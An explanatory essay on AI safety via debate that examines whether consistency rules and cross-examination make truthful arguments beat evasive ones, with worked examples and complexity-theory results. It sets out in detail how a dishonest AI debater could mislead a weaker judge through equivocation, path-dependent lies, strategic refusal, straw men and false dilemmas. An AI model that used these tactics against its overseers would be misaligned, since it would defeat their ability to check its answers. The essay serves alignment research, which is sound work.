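# Do consistency rules in AI debate favour truthful arguments over evasive ones?

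## How AI debate works and where evasion enters

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems to give true answers to questions that their human supervisors could not answer or check alone. Two AI debaters argue before a judge, a weaker person or model, who picks the winner. Winning is rewarded in training, and the hope is that over many debates the debaters learn to tell the truth because it wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). The method could fail if a debater with a false answer can win by avoiding saying anything definite. Researchers have responded with consistency rules, which make a debater lose, or risk losing, when its statements contradict each other.

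### The problem of judging what one could not find

Training an AI system on human feedback requires someone who can recognise good work. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how hard that is. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper. There are other tasks they can't perform but can easily judge by watching, such as a backflip by a robot with an unusual body. In the hardest tasks, answers can have flaws too subtle for the judge to notice. A second AI system could point out a flaw, but that criticism may be wrong, and so may any objection to it. A debate continues this exchange until the judge has enough information to decide.

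*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) gives a practical example. An AI system writes legal contracts several thousand pages long, and even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check that a contract does what the client wanted. If a second system picks out a few lines and claims that they defeat the client's purpose, a lawyer can read those lines and quickly decide whether the claim is right, without having to search the whole contract.

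The problem extends beyond long documents. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, consider an AI agent doing a social science research project. It might compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and then write up the most surprising one. A reader of the finished paper could easily miss this selection, and a reward based on the reader's impression would then teach the agent to do it again.

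### The rules of 2018

The simplest version of the game has five rules.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole debate and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own probability of winning.

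Irving and colleagues suggest instructing the judge to pick the agent "who said the most useful true thing". Training would use self-play, the method behind the strongest Go programs, in which a model plays against itself and improves as its opponent does. A second model could learn to predict human verdicts, so that people need not judge every debate. After training, the model can give its answer without a debate, as in step 2.

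Beth Barnes, who ran trials of debate with human players at OpenAI, stressed in a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan that debate is a training signal, and that a single transcript is evidence for the winning answer only if the loser raised the relevant criticisms. A win over a weak opponent therefore gives the judge very little evidence that the answer is right.

The proposal rests on a claim its inventors call central: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this is true, they hope that the game's Nash equilibria (pairs of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone) have both debaters telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Neither debater has to lie, since both are free to defend the same answer. Experimenters nevertheless tend to set an honest debater, who defends the correct answer truthfully, against a dishonest one,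 who is assigned a worse answer and defends it by any means the rules allow. If the honest debater beats every dishonest one they can set against it, honesty is the better strategy, and training that finds the best strategy should find honesty.

Whether the central claim holds in a given setting is still an empirical question, as Irving and colleagues said from the start. In one condition of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised the accuracy of one language model judge, GPT-5.2, from 84.85% to 90.40% and lowered that of another, Claude Sonnet 4, from 85.26% to 78.95%. The drop is not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = .068) and the rise only just is (p = .044), so neither result deserves much weight alone. Still, the direction of the effect may depend on the judge, so it would be odd to treat the claim as settled.

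### One line of argument

The standard example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for a trip to Bali, which the judge had not considered. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them can think of nothing else to say that could change the judge's mind, and resigns.

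The debate does not end when the judge feels certain. The judge might have thought Bali was obviously right after Bob's opening, and then thought the same of Alaska after the passport objection.

The debate leaves out many relevant points. Nobody discusses Bali's beaches, the pleasant Alaskan summer, or the fact that Hawaii is warm and Americans need no passport to go there. The full justification for an answer is a tree of all the relevant points, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on, which is far too big to show to anyone. A debate follows a single path down the tree, and the idea is that a path chosen by two strong opponents is evidence about the rest. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur cannot evaluate the moves, but the winner is probably the better player. Barnes described debate to Filan as one debater holding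 a tree of claims in its head while the other walks down it looking for a flawed leaf. If a capable critic picks the most suspicious leaf it can find and that leaf is sound, this is evidence that the whole tree is sound.

Debate works this way only if the debaters stay on one path. Suppose Alice had answered Bob's suggestion of Bali with "Wait, no… Hawaii!" Under the 2018 rules, Bob should win, because by switching to Hawaii Alice has conceded that Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. If debaters could switch without penalty, one in trouble could always open a new branch, and the judge would reach the end of the debate without learning anything reliable about any branch.

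This rule would be harsh between people, because changing one's mind when somebody makes a good point is usually a virtue. Irving and colleagues accept it because they care about the end of training, when both debaters already open with their best arguments. Before then, the rule penalises an honest correction as much as an evasion, though it does push debaters to look for the best answer before they speak.

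### Lying, equivocating and evading

Openly switching answers is a clumsy way to evade. Suppose the trip starts in ten days, expedited service takes two weeks, and Bob still has to defend Bali.

Bob could lie outright and say that expedited service takes three days. Alice can refute this by quoting the passport office's published processing time. The central claim fits this case best because the lie is specific and the refutation takes one line.

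Bob could equivocate, that is, use one phrase in two senses and choose whichever suits the current challenge. He might claim that the passport "will be ready in time". If Alice questions the processing time, he can say "ready" means that the office will have approved the application by then, which may well be true. If she asks how the traveller will board the plane, he can say it means that the traveller will have the passport in hand, which the argument requires but which is false. Neither sense supports the whole argument, but Alice can only challenge one point at a time.

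Or Bob could evade, which means avoiding any statement specific enough for an opponent to refute or contradict. If he is asked what date the passport will arrive, he might reply that delivery times vary, that the question is too narrow, and that Alaska is very cold in February. Alice can complain about this, but Bob hasn't given a date for her to refute.

The central claim, as Irving and colleagues worded it, does not cover evasion, because it compares the difficulty of lying with the difficulty of refuting a lie and so assumes that a debater has lied. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* instead requires that avoiding getting caught in a lie be harder than refuting one. This version is more demanding, and evasive debaters are good at not getting caught. None of the five rules requires a debater to answer a question, so dodging hurts Bob only if the judge notices and holds it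 against him.

A vague answer can be honest, since sometimes nobody knows when the passport will come. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater for admitting ignorance, but only if the debater also argues successfully that the ignorance is justified. For instance, Alice might claim that Alaska and Bali are too dissimilar to compare with confidence. Bob can attack that claim by naming an advantage of Bali that no comparable advantage of Alaska offsets. Alice can lose the debate by making this claim, a risk she would not take if she were evasive.

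### Four kinds of consistency rule

The rules that researchers have tried or proposed against shifty debaters fall into four kinds.

- Precommitment requires a debater to state its answer, or some more detailed claim, before the opponent moves, with no right to change it later.
- Holding a debater to the transcript means that it loses if it abandons or contradicts what it said earlier in the same debate, as Alice does by jumping to Hawaii.
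- Agreement between a claim and its parts means that a debater who claims there are 25 primes below 100 must also give counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and the two counts must sum to 25.
- Cross-examination lets the opponent question copies of a debater that cannot see what happened later in the debate, and quote their answers to the judge.

Precommitment stops a liar from waiting to see which falsehood the evidence favours before choosing one. In the 2018 paper's only machine experiment, debaters revealed pixels of a handwritten digit, and liars did much worse when they had to name their false digit in advance.

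The prime-counting rule comes from an example in the same paper. If the total is wrong and the halves sum to it, at least one half must be wrong. The opponent picks that half as the subject of the next round, where the debater has to split it again. This step, called recursion, reduces a dispute about an enormous object to a dispute about a single number. Ordinary arguments don't split into parts that sum so exactly, so Li and colleagues propose a further condition for claims that rest on human judgment. A debater also loses if the opponent shows that the debater's claim is too sensitive to small errors in its parts. Their example of an objectionable claim rests on 50 supporting papers out of 99, so a single bad paper would reverse the conclusion.

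Cross-examination targets a trick that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls path-dependent lying. The dishonest debater treats a proposition as true if the argument goes one way and as false if it goes another, and the judge doesn't see the contradiction because only one path is ever played out. Bob's "ready" is a variant in which he repeats the same sentence but changes what the word means. Questioning a copy of the debater that doesn't know which way the argument went makes it harder to tailor the answer. Barnes told Filan that this was one reason debate came to seem more promising to her, and that it can't be done with people because nobody can save a copy of a human debater.

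All of these rules detect mismatches between statements, so they need statements to compare. Precommitment and the parts rule require debaters to provide some, because refusing to name an answer or give the two counts is not a legal move. The other two rules are less effective against evasion, because a transcript full of "it depends" contains few contradictions, and a copy of the debater under cross-examination can dodge a question as well as the original can.

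### Why a debate has to end in something the judge can check

Consistency rules also have a limit unrelated to evasion. Suppose Alice claims that a coin landed heads, Bob claims that it landed tails, and nobody ever shows the coin. Both can stick to their story through any amount of questioning and satisfy every rule in the list, but the judge still can't tell who is right. Irving and colleagues use the coin to explain why debaters must be able to reveal evidence that cannot be a lie. Such evidence is a checkable detail, a small fact that the judge can verify without trusting either debater, for example a pixel, a quotation from a web page, or one step of a computation.

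OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language post published alongside the paper, describes a party-game version. Two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see. They may lie about it, but each may also reveal one pixel to the judge, and that pixel is always genuine. Alice truthfully says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who is arguing for a dog, has to explain the green, so he says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now needs another lie that fits everything said so far. When he runs out of plausible ones, Alice reveals the pixel they disagree about and wins.

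OpenAI staff played this game informally and found that the honest player tended to win, so they usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information to give the liar a chance. They published no counts, and people who enjoy the game are not a representative sample, so this is an encouraging anecdote about a very favourable case.

The game also shows how a checkable detail can make silence informative. If Alice lies about a pixel's colour, Bob can expose the lie at once by revealing that pixel. So when she claims that a pixel is green and he doesn't reveal it, the judge can take his silence as an admission that she is right. Bob's refusal to engage now weakens his case, which it did not when he was talking vaguely about delivery times.

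In theory, long arguments can end the same way. In another example from Irving and colleagues, Alice says that a proof thousands of pages long is wrong and that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob defends the lemma, and they argue until the dispute comes down to one inference. A judge who has never met the concepts in it may still be able to see whether the last line follows from three lines that both debaters accept. Alice cannot switch to another page if she is losing, because her opening claim gave the location of the first error. Irving and colleagues expected readers to find this procedure unsettling, and they acknowledge that a step can look logical to a judge who does not understand its terms and still contain a flaw.

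The passport dispute can be settled because a passport office publishes its processing times. If Alice and Bob had ended up disagreeing about whether glaciers are worth more than beaches, the judge would have had no such fact to check. Irving and colleagues concede that one can believe debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

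## The argument that a liar must commit or contradict itself

Alice can check Bob's claim about the passport only if its meaning stays the same while she checks it. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran debates between people at OpenAI in 2019 and found that dishonest debaters could avoid refutation by changing what their words meant. In *Writeup* (2020) they proposed cross-examination as a remedy. They argued informally that a liar questioned about the details of its case must either commit to them, which lets the honest debater attack any false detail, or contradict itself, which the judge can see.

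### Two primes between 5 and 10

In their example, Bob, the dishonest debater, claims there are 9 primes up to 20, and Alice correctly says there are 8. Bob's total depends on a claim that there are 5 primes up to 10. Alice says there are 4 (2, 3, 5 and 7), and the next round is about this count. Bob now splits his 5 into 3 primes up to 5 and 2 primes between 5 and 10.

These counts satisfy the rule that the parts must add up to the whole, but Alice still can't show that Bob made an error. If she attacks the count of 2, Bob can say that "between 5 and 10" includes 5, so the two primes are 5 and 7. If she objects that he has then counted 5 twice, he can say that "between" leaves 5 out. This removes the double counting but leaves only one prime, 7, in the upper range. Bob needs one meaning of "between" to defend the count and another to defend the sum, and he can use both if he never has to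 defend the count and the sum at the same time.

In the general case, Bob argues for Y by claiming that X is true and that X implies Y. But X is ambiguous. One reading, X1, is true but does not imply Y, while the other, X2, implies Y but is false. If Alice challenges X, Bob says he meant X1, and if she challenges the step from X to Y, he relies on X2. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

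If a phrase has only two readings, Alice can ask Bob which one he means. This is harder when a phrase has more readings than the debaters have room to sort out. In these debates, a claim and its supporting points had to fit into 250 characters. One debate was about an iceberg with an air bubble inside it, floating in a tub, and depended on the iceberg's "displacement". "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air. Its displacement could mean the volume the ice takes up below the waterline or the larger volume of water its weight pushes aside, and "weight" also has two meanings. The judge can't solve this by ruling against whoever is ambiguous, because the honest debater will inevitably say ambiguous things too.

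### Questioning a saved copy

In each round under the 2020 rules, both debaters write an argument of two to four claims and then object to parts of each other's argument. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round, and the judge decides the whole debate on the last round. Instead of making an argument, a debater may cross-examine:

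1. Alice picks something Bob wrote earlier, which can be a claim, an objection or an answer to a previous cross-examination.
2. She writes a question about it of at most 200 characters.
3. The organisers create a copy of Bob as he was immediately after writing that text.
4. The copy, which knows nothing about what happened afterwards, answers in at most 200 characters.
5. Alice may ask the same question a moderate number of times, such as ten, and choose which answer to show the judge.
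6. The question and the chosen answer go into the transcript.

All this takes place outside the main debate, so Alice can ask many questions without using up the judge's time, and she can ask them before she decides what to attack. In the primes debate, she asks a copy of Bob to define "between 5 and 10" using the signs for less than, greater than and equal to. The copy replies that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. Alice then attacks the count of 2, and if Bob claims that the range includes 5, she shows the judge his copy's definition. If the copy had included 5, she would have accepted the count and attacked the sum.

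The rule that holds a debater to the transcript cannot force a liar to commit to an answer. A commenter on the post described a guessing game in which one player thinks of a word and the other asks questions about it. The first player can cheat by switching words whenever the guesser gets close, as long as the new word fits every answer so far. The transcript then contains no contradiction, although the player never had a fixed word. If a copy of the player had been saved at the start and asked for the word, it would have had to name one.

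Unlike human debaters, language models need no substitute for copying. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) suggests questioning several copies of the same model separately or, more efficiently, querying one model without showing it the earlier messages of the debate.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a stricter version. At any point, a debater may erase its opponent's memory of the debate and ask whether some proposition is true or false. The answer goes back into the main debate, and the opponent incurs a penalty if it contradicts that answer. Under the 2020 rules, a contradiction was only evidence for the judge to weigh, and a copy could give any answer that fitted the limit, including "your question makes no sense". Allowing only "true" or "false" prevents a debater from evading the question this way. But it also forces an honest debater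 to choose one when the question really makes no sense, or when the answer depends on a definition that nobody has given, as with "Are viruses alive?"

For debaters of unlimited ability, cross-examination extends the problems that debate can settle from a class called PSPACE to the more complex class NEXP.

### Commit, contradict or refuse

Barnes and colleagues work through the liar's options with the iceberg. Bob argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the tub overflows. Alice asks copies of Bob whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the ice and air below the waterline or only the ice.

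If the copies mostly answer that it refers to the ice alone, Alice can attack the step from displacement to overflowing, because the tub overflows only if the total displacement increases and Bob has said nothing about the total. If they mostly answer that it refers to the ice and the air, she can attack the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking. One step of Bob's argument therefore fails whichever answer he commits to.

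If the copies instead give different answers, Alice can quote two that conflict, and the judge may recognise the conflict without knowing much about floating ice. This is a large part of the appeal of cross-examination. The judge still needs some understanding, because two answers can differ without conflicting. A commenter gave the example of "dog" and "canine", which mean the same thing in most debates but not all.

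Bob's remaining option is to refuse to answer, or to say that neither reading is right. Barnes and colleagues hope that Alice can then rephrase the question to meet his complaint and, if he keeps objecting, quote his replies to show that he is being evasive. This is the weakest of their three answers. If a liar commits to a reading, Alice can attack the false step, and if he contradicts himself, she can point to two statements that can't both be true. If he refuses, she can show only that he seems unhelpful, as honest people sometimes do for good reasons.

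The write-up acknowledges that a debater could break the argument by being so evasive that it neither identifies the flaw in its case nor contradicts itself. It argues, however, that such a debater would also have trouble winning, because it needs specific claims to advance an argument. Suppose Alice asks a copy of Bob whether C is true, and the copy says that C is "framed in the wrong way". She can quote this answer as soon as Bob relies on C, which stops him from using a claim he would not affirm.

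This is a good reply when Bob needs C. It is much weaker if he can win without building a case, for example because the judge already leans towards his answer. The 2020 format is meant to prevent this by making both debaters argue constructively for their own position, but a debater can write a token argument and put all its effort into objections.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) contains a formal case in which a dishonest debater can succeed by saying nothing useful. A world consists of a long list of features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the debaters reveal features to the judge. The question is whether the first K features are all 1. If they are, the honest debater may have to reveal all of them, while the dishonest debater only has to avoid helping. Suppose K is 10 and the honest debater has time to reveal only the first 8. A judge who treats the other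 two as coin flips will give the true answer a probability of one in four. The dishonest debater has not contradicted itself, because it has said nothing about those two features. Cross-examination would help here if the judge penalised a debater whose copies would not say whether the ninth feature was 1.

Barnes and colleagues remain hopeful about cross-examination, but think some mixture of evasion and inconsistency may defeat it. They also worry that a dishonest debater might aim for a draw by delaying and creating confusion, and that cross-examination could give it new ways to do so.

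### How much a refusal is worth

A constructed example shows how much Bob's chances of winning depend on how the judge treats refusals. Suppose Bob wins 10% of the time if he commits to the details of his false case. The judge punishes him with probability c if he contradicts himself and with probability e if he refuses to answer. In both of these cases, he wins if he isn't punished. The last column of the table uses c = 0.8 and e = 0.4.

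| What Bob does | His chance of winning | With c = 0.8 and e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 10% | 10% |
| Contradicts himself | 1 − c | 20% |
| Refuses to answer | 1 − e | 60% |

Bob will refuse, and win 60% of his debates. Improving the detection of contradictions by raising c from 0.8 to 0.99 would not help Alice, because Bob was not going to contradict himself anyway. In this example, cross-examination only makes the liar evade instead of equivocate. Lying loses more often than it wins only if c and e both exceed 0.5, and Bob does at least as well by committing only if both reach 0.9.

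Alice could ask again, as Barnes and colleagues suggest. If Bob refuses to answer three questions, and the judge decides independently each time whether to punish him, he escapes punishment with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. It seems more likely, though, that a judge who doesn't punish one refusal won't punish the next. If 40% of judges punish any refusal and the other 60% never do, Bob still wins 60% of the time however often she asks.

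A judge who is harsher on refusals will also hurt honest debaters. Suppose Alice has to reject a badly framed question in a quarter of her debates, and the judge punishes refusals with probability 0.9. She then loses 22.5% of her debates for this reason alone. To avoid this, the judge has to tell justified refusals from evasive ones, which may take some of the expertise the judge lacks.

Catching contradictions has a similar drawback, because an honest debater whose answers vary only slightly can also look inconsistent. Suppose Alice asks five copies of Bob a question with two possible answers, and each copy independently gives the first answer with probability 0.7. All five agree with probability 0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵, or about 17%, so she sees a disagreement about 83% of the time. If Bob puts the question to five copies of an honest debater who gives the same answer 95% of the time, they disagree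 with probability 1 − 0.95⁵ − 0.05⁵, or about 23%.

Asking more copies raises both numbers. With ten, which is roughly what the 2020 rules allow, the liar's copies disagree 97% of the time and the honest debater's 40%. It would help to show the judge all ten answers and count a contradiction only when at least two copies dissent. That rule would still catch this liar about 85% of the time, and the honest debater only about 9%. But the 2020 rules let the questioner choose which answer to show, so Bob can pick out Alice's one slip in ten as easily as Alice can pick out one of his.

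Bob can also choose questions that an honest debater wouldn't answer consistently. A commenter imagined a question, similar to the puzzle about a tree falling in a forest, so abstruse and irrelevant to the debate that two copies of an honest debater would probably answer it differently. The judge would have to recognise that such a disagreement means nothing. The 95% figure is an assumption, and a real debater's consistency would vary with the question.

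### What else the argument needs

Even if the judge reliably punishes contradictions and refusals, Bob can commit to a consistent false case. Committing is a losing move only if every such case contains a flaw, Alice can find it, and the judge can see it once she points it out.

In mathematics, true premises and valid steps can't lead to a false conclusion, so an argument that there are 9 primes up to 20 must contain a flaw, even if it is consistent. It is less clear what counts as a flaw in an argument about where to go on vacation. Bob could make ten true statements about Bali without mentioning the passport. Barnes and colleagues saw something similar in their debates, where the dishonest debater would break the problem down in a misleading way and then fill in claims that were individually true. Their rules let Alice object to the structure of an argument as well as to a particular claim,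 so she can raise the problem. Cross-examination adds little in such a case, because every copy of Bob will stand by the same true statements.

Alice's ability to find the flaw depends on what she knows. Barnes and colleagues assume that the debaters are copies of the same model and therefore know the same things. Alice can then predict how Bob's copies will answer or, if their answers vary, how often they will give each one. One commenter doubted that being copies was enough. If two copies of a person raced to solve different puzzles, each would concentrate on their own and learn little about the other's. The reply was that the debaters could share their internal computations as well as their trained weights, making them more like one model consulted twice. Even this would not help with the obfuscated arguments problem, in which Bob's argument is so long that neither debater can find the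 mistake.

Bob's copies also need to agree with each other, so that Alice has no contradiction to quote, without letting her predict their answers. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of each other and a team loses if its members play different moves. If a team always plays rock, the other team will play paper. If the members choose at random, they will usually fail to match, and they can't agree on a move in secret. The researchers think that games of this kind have no equilibrium, meaning that whatever the players do, one of them would gain by changing strategy. Training might then produce strange or unstable behaviour, and the debaters would not necessarily settle on honesty.

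Finally, the judge may miss a flaw that Alice has found and explained. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* describes arguments that a debater can make in one round but that the honest player needs many rounds to rebut. If the debate ends before then, the judge sees a plausible argument and only part of the rebuttal.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes two tactics that could also get past a judge without any inconsistency. A straw man replaces the opponent's claim with a weaker or more extreme one and refutes that. In the paper's example, the defence argues that one timestamp is uncertain, and the other side replies that the defence wants the court to ignore all electronic evidence. A false dilemma offers two options, leaves out plausible alternatives, and often treats the rejection of one option as proof of the other. Every copy of a debater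 might stand by the same straw man or false dilemma. A straw man should be easier to expose, because the judge can look up what the opponent wrote. To expose a false dilemma, Alice has to name the missing alternative and persuade the judge that it is plausible.

### Shah and bhauth on penalties and concepts

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher, argued about these conditions with a user called bhauth in the comments on the post *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*. In bhauth's example, you are debating the inventor of a box that supposedly produces electricity forever, in front of your boss. You say that perpetual motion is impossible, but your boss has never heard of the idea. The inventor plugs something in, the box produces a little electricity, and your boss is convinced.

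Shah offered several responses. You could argue that the demonstration shows only that the box produces some electricity, not an infinite amount. You could break the claim that perpetual motion is impossible into smaller claims until you reached one that your boss could test by experiment. If the inventor knows that the box can't work, you could cross-examine him and show that in other contexts he agrees that such machines are impossible. If he sincerely believes in the box, Shah considered the case out of scope, because debate is meant to get the best answer that the AI's own knowledge allows.

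bhauth pointed out that both debaters are the same AI in different contexts, so whatever cross-examination reveals about one should hold for the other. Shah replied that it affects their strategies differently. An honest strategy gives the same answers in every context, while a dishonest one has to say in some contexts that the machine is possible and in others that it is not. Penalising inconsistency therefore gives an advantage to any debater that plays honestly, and one should expect training to encourage honesty. bhauth also objected that if one had an honest strategy available, one could just ask it and skip the debate. Shah's argument does not require having one in advance, though. It says that honesty would score better, which gives training a reason to find it.

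bhauth's next objection was harder to answer. The debater now has two goals: to persuade the judge, and to keep its position on each sub-argument fixed. bhauth called the second goal ill-defined, because it is unclear how to count. Are all sub-arguments worth the same? Can a debater merge several into one, so that changing its mind about all of them costs a single penalty? What if several of them depend on one deeper claim? Shah did not answer these questions in the thread.

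In a debate like the one about primes, the result depends on Bob's single definition of "between", so he should lose if he contradicts it. In a case built from fifty pieces of evidence, an honest debater could easily change its estimate for one piece without much affecting the conclusion, and a fixed penalty would punish that change as heavily as a lie on which the whole case depended. The 2020 rules avoid setting a number by leaving the penalty to the judge, but the judge then has to know which contradictions matter. bhauth's objection seems right for arguments that weigh a lot of evidence, and much less worrying for arguments in which every step is necessary.

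They also disagreed, without resolving it, about how far a judge can follow an argument with unfamiliar concepts. Shah thought the argument about the box could be split into separate claims. Energy can't be created or destroyed, electricity is a form of energy, the box has no infinite source of energy, and these three claims imply that it can't run for ever. The inventor has to dispute one of the four, and the debate continues on that one alone. Your boss can then reach the right verdict without understanding why perpetual motion is impossible. bhauth asked what happens if the judge wants to know what "energy" or "conservation" means and nobody can explain it. Shah did not expect such a large gap, given unlimited time and explanation, and wanted to keep the judge close to the debaters in ability. bhauth thought that roughly every 35 IQ points already makes a gap this large between people.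 Shah replied that disagreements between people get far less time and explanation than he had in mind.

The primes debate avoids the problem because anyone who can test whether 7 is prime can judge its last round. The dispute over the box might end just as simply, with an experiment that your boss can run. But bhauth doubted that anyone could derive a general law from a practical number of experiments without abstractions that the judge lacks, and the cross-examination procedure doesn't guarantee that this is possible. Bob's answers may be clear and consistent but use terms that the judge doesn't understand.

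### Telling the judge that one debater is honest

Barnes and colleagues instruct the judge to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. The judge can then treat any claim both debaters agree on as true, and if there is compelling evidence that one of them has lied or misled, that debater should lose. This lets the judge look for evidence of a lie instead of weighing the overall strength of two cases, which is much harder.

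In the constructed example, the instruction should raise c, because a clear contradiction now settles the debate. It may also raise e, since a debater who won't answer reasonable questions looks less like the honest one. But a judge who believes honest debaters never mislead may treat an honest debater's slip as proof of lying, which would make the 23% figure more serious.

The assumption will often be false, especially early in training, when both debaters may be lying. Barnes and colleagues argue that this does not affect which strategy is best, because honesty only has to beat each dishonest strategy more than half the time, however the judge decides debates between two liars. But it could prevent training from finding that strategy. Reinforcement learning usually improves a model in small steps, each of which has to increase its reward. If only complete honesty beats dishonesty, a debater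 that tells three lies where it used to tell five may win no more often, so training would not reinforce the improvement. Barnes and colleagues listed this among their unresolved concerns.

A commenter replied that debate would still discourage lying, even if both debaters lie. If many debates end when one debater is caught in a lie, the more blatant liar will, on average, tell a catchable lie sooner and so lose more often. This seems right, but it only rewards debaters for telling fewer catchable lies, which they can do by lying more subtly or saying less. The commenter added that much depends on how far judges reward a debater for being right about a side issue, because a debater caught in a lie will start arguing that the point was irrelevant.

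Another approach is to change the scoring. In an example from *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, two AI systems advise a human, who picks a winner after each exchange. The winner gets 1 point and the other loses 2. The points accumulate, and a debater can concede at any time. This gives a liar a reason to concede partway. A false argument that fools the human earns 1 point, but if the debate continues and the opponent exposes it, the liar loses 2 and ends up 1 point down. If the opponent always exposes the false argument when the debate continues, and conceding loses no further points, the liar does better to concede whenever the chance of another exchange is above one half.

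The result changes if the human sometimes fails to recognise the exposure and awards the liar another point. Suppose the debate always continues for one more exchange, and the human recognises the exposure with probability d. The liar's expected score from the false argument is then 1 − 2d + (1 − d), or 2 − 3d, which is positive whenever d is below two-thirds. If the human recognises half of all exposures, for example, the liar gains an average of half a point by lying instead of conceding.

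## What proofs show when debaters have unlimited ability

In the informal argument for cross-examination, Bob's chances depended on what the judge noticed. Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems take to solve, removes this uncertainty by treating the judge as a computer program that never makes a mistake and the debaters as able to compute anything. Under these assumptions, one can prove which questions an honest debater is certain to win and see which steps of the proof need a consistency rule.

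### The judge as a program

The program's only limit is that it must run in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. A program that takes n³ steps on a question of n characters needs a million steps for 100 characters. One that takes 2ⁿ steps, which is exponential time, needs about 10³⁰, which would take the fastest supercomputers tens of thousands of years. Irving and colleagues use the polynomial limit to represent what a human judge can manage.

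Four classes of yes-or-no problem matter here.

- P contains the problems that the judge can solve alone.
- NP contains the problems for which the judge can check a "yes" once somebody supplies the evidence. Finding a seating plan that keeps every pair of enemies at a large wedding apart may be very hard, but anyone can check a finished plan.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An example is whether the first player can force a win in Go when the number of turns is limited. There may be no short evidence for a "yes", because a winning strategy needs a reply to everything the opponent might do.
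- NEXP is like NP, except that the evidence may be exponentially long. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) defines classes of this kind by the time T it takes to verify a proof that the answer is "yes". A polynomial T gives NP and an exponential T gives NEXP.

Each class contains the ones listed before it. NEXP is provably larger than P. Nearly all theorists believe that PSPACE is also larger than P, but nobody has proved it.

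A single adviser who supplies evidence lets the judge settle NP problems. The judge says "yes" if there is some statement x that passes the judge's check. With two debaters, the answer is "yes" if there is a statement x by Alice such that, for every reply y by Bob, the judge still sides with Alice. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". A textbook theorem shows that every PSPACE problem can be written in this alternating form with a polynomial number of turns, so Irving and colleagues need only let the debaters supply the statements. If both play perfectly, the right answer wins. In the Go example, the debaters play the game and the judge counts the score.

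Debate under these rules can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because a program could work out who wins under perfect play by trying every possible debate in turn. This would take exponential time, but the program would need memory for only one transcript at a time.

### Counting primes by halves

The prime-counting debate shows how the judge can do so little work. There are six primes from 0 to 15 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Bob claims there are seven. In each round, he splits the disputed range into halves and gives a count for each, and Alice picks a half whose count is false.

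| Disputed range | Bob's count | True count | Bob's split | Alice picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | none in 14, 1 in 15 | 15 |

Bob now has to defend the claim that 15 is prime, and the judge can divide it by 3.

Sixteen numbers take four rounds because 16 is 2⁴. A range of 2⁴⁰ numbers, about 1.1 trillion, takes 40 rounds, and the judge does 40 additions and one primality test. A computer could count the primes below 2⁴⁰ without any debate. For the primes below 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ steps, while the debate would take 1,000 rounds.

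The procedure depends on the rule that Bob's counts for the two halves must add up to his total. If his total is 1 too high, he could make one half 5 too high and the other 4 too low, but that only gives Alice two false counts to choose from. If the judge didn't check the addition, Bob could give the true counts for both halves, 4 and 2, and still claim a total of 7, which would leave Alice with no false half to pursue.

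The rule does not harm an honest debater. If Bob's total is right, he can give the true count at every split, and the last number will pass the test whichever halves Alice picks.

Halving also works on a long computation. Suppose Bob claims that a program prints "yes" after 2⁴⁰ steps. He gives a snapshot of its memory at the halfway point, and Alice says whether the error lies before or after it. After 40 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can run. Instead of adding up, the two halves must use the same snapshot where they meet. Otherwise Bob could use a truthful snapshot for the first half and a doctored one for the second.

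### Snapshots too large to write down

This procedure needs snapshots that fit into the debate. They always fit for problems in PSPACE, which can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. If a program uses more memory than the judge could ever read, Bob can only describe each snapshot, and his descriptions will be ambiguous.

A short description of a large memory is very ambiguous. A memory of 1,000 bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, while a description of 100 bits can take at most 2¹⁰⁰ forms, so on average each form has to cover at least 2⁹⁰⁰ states. Alice could have asked about both readings of Bob's "between 5 and 10", but she can't ask about 2⁹⁰⁰ states.

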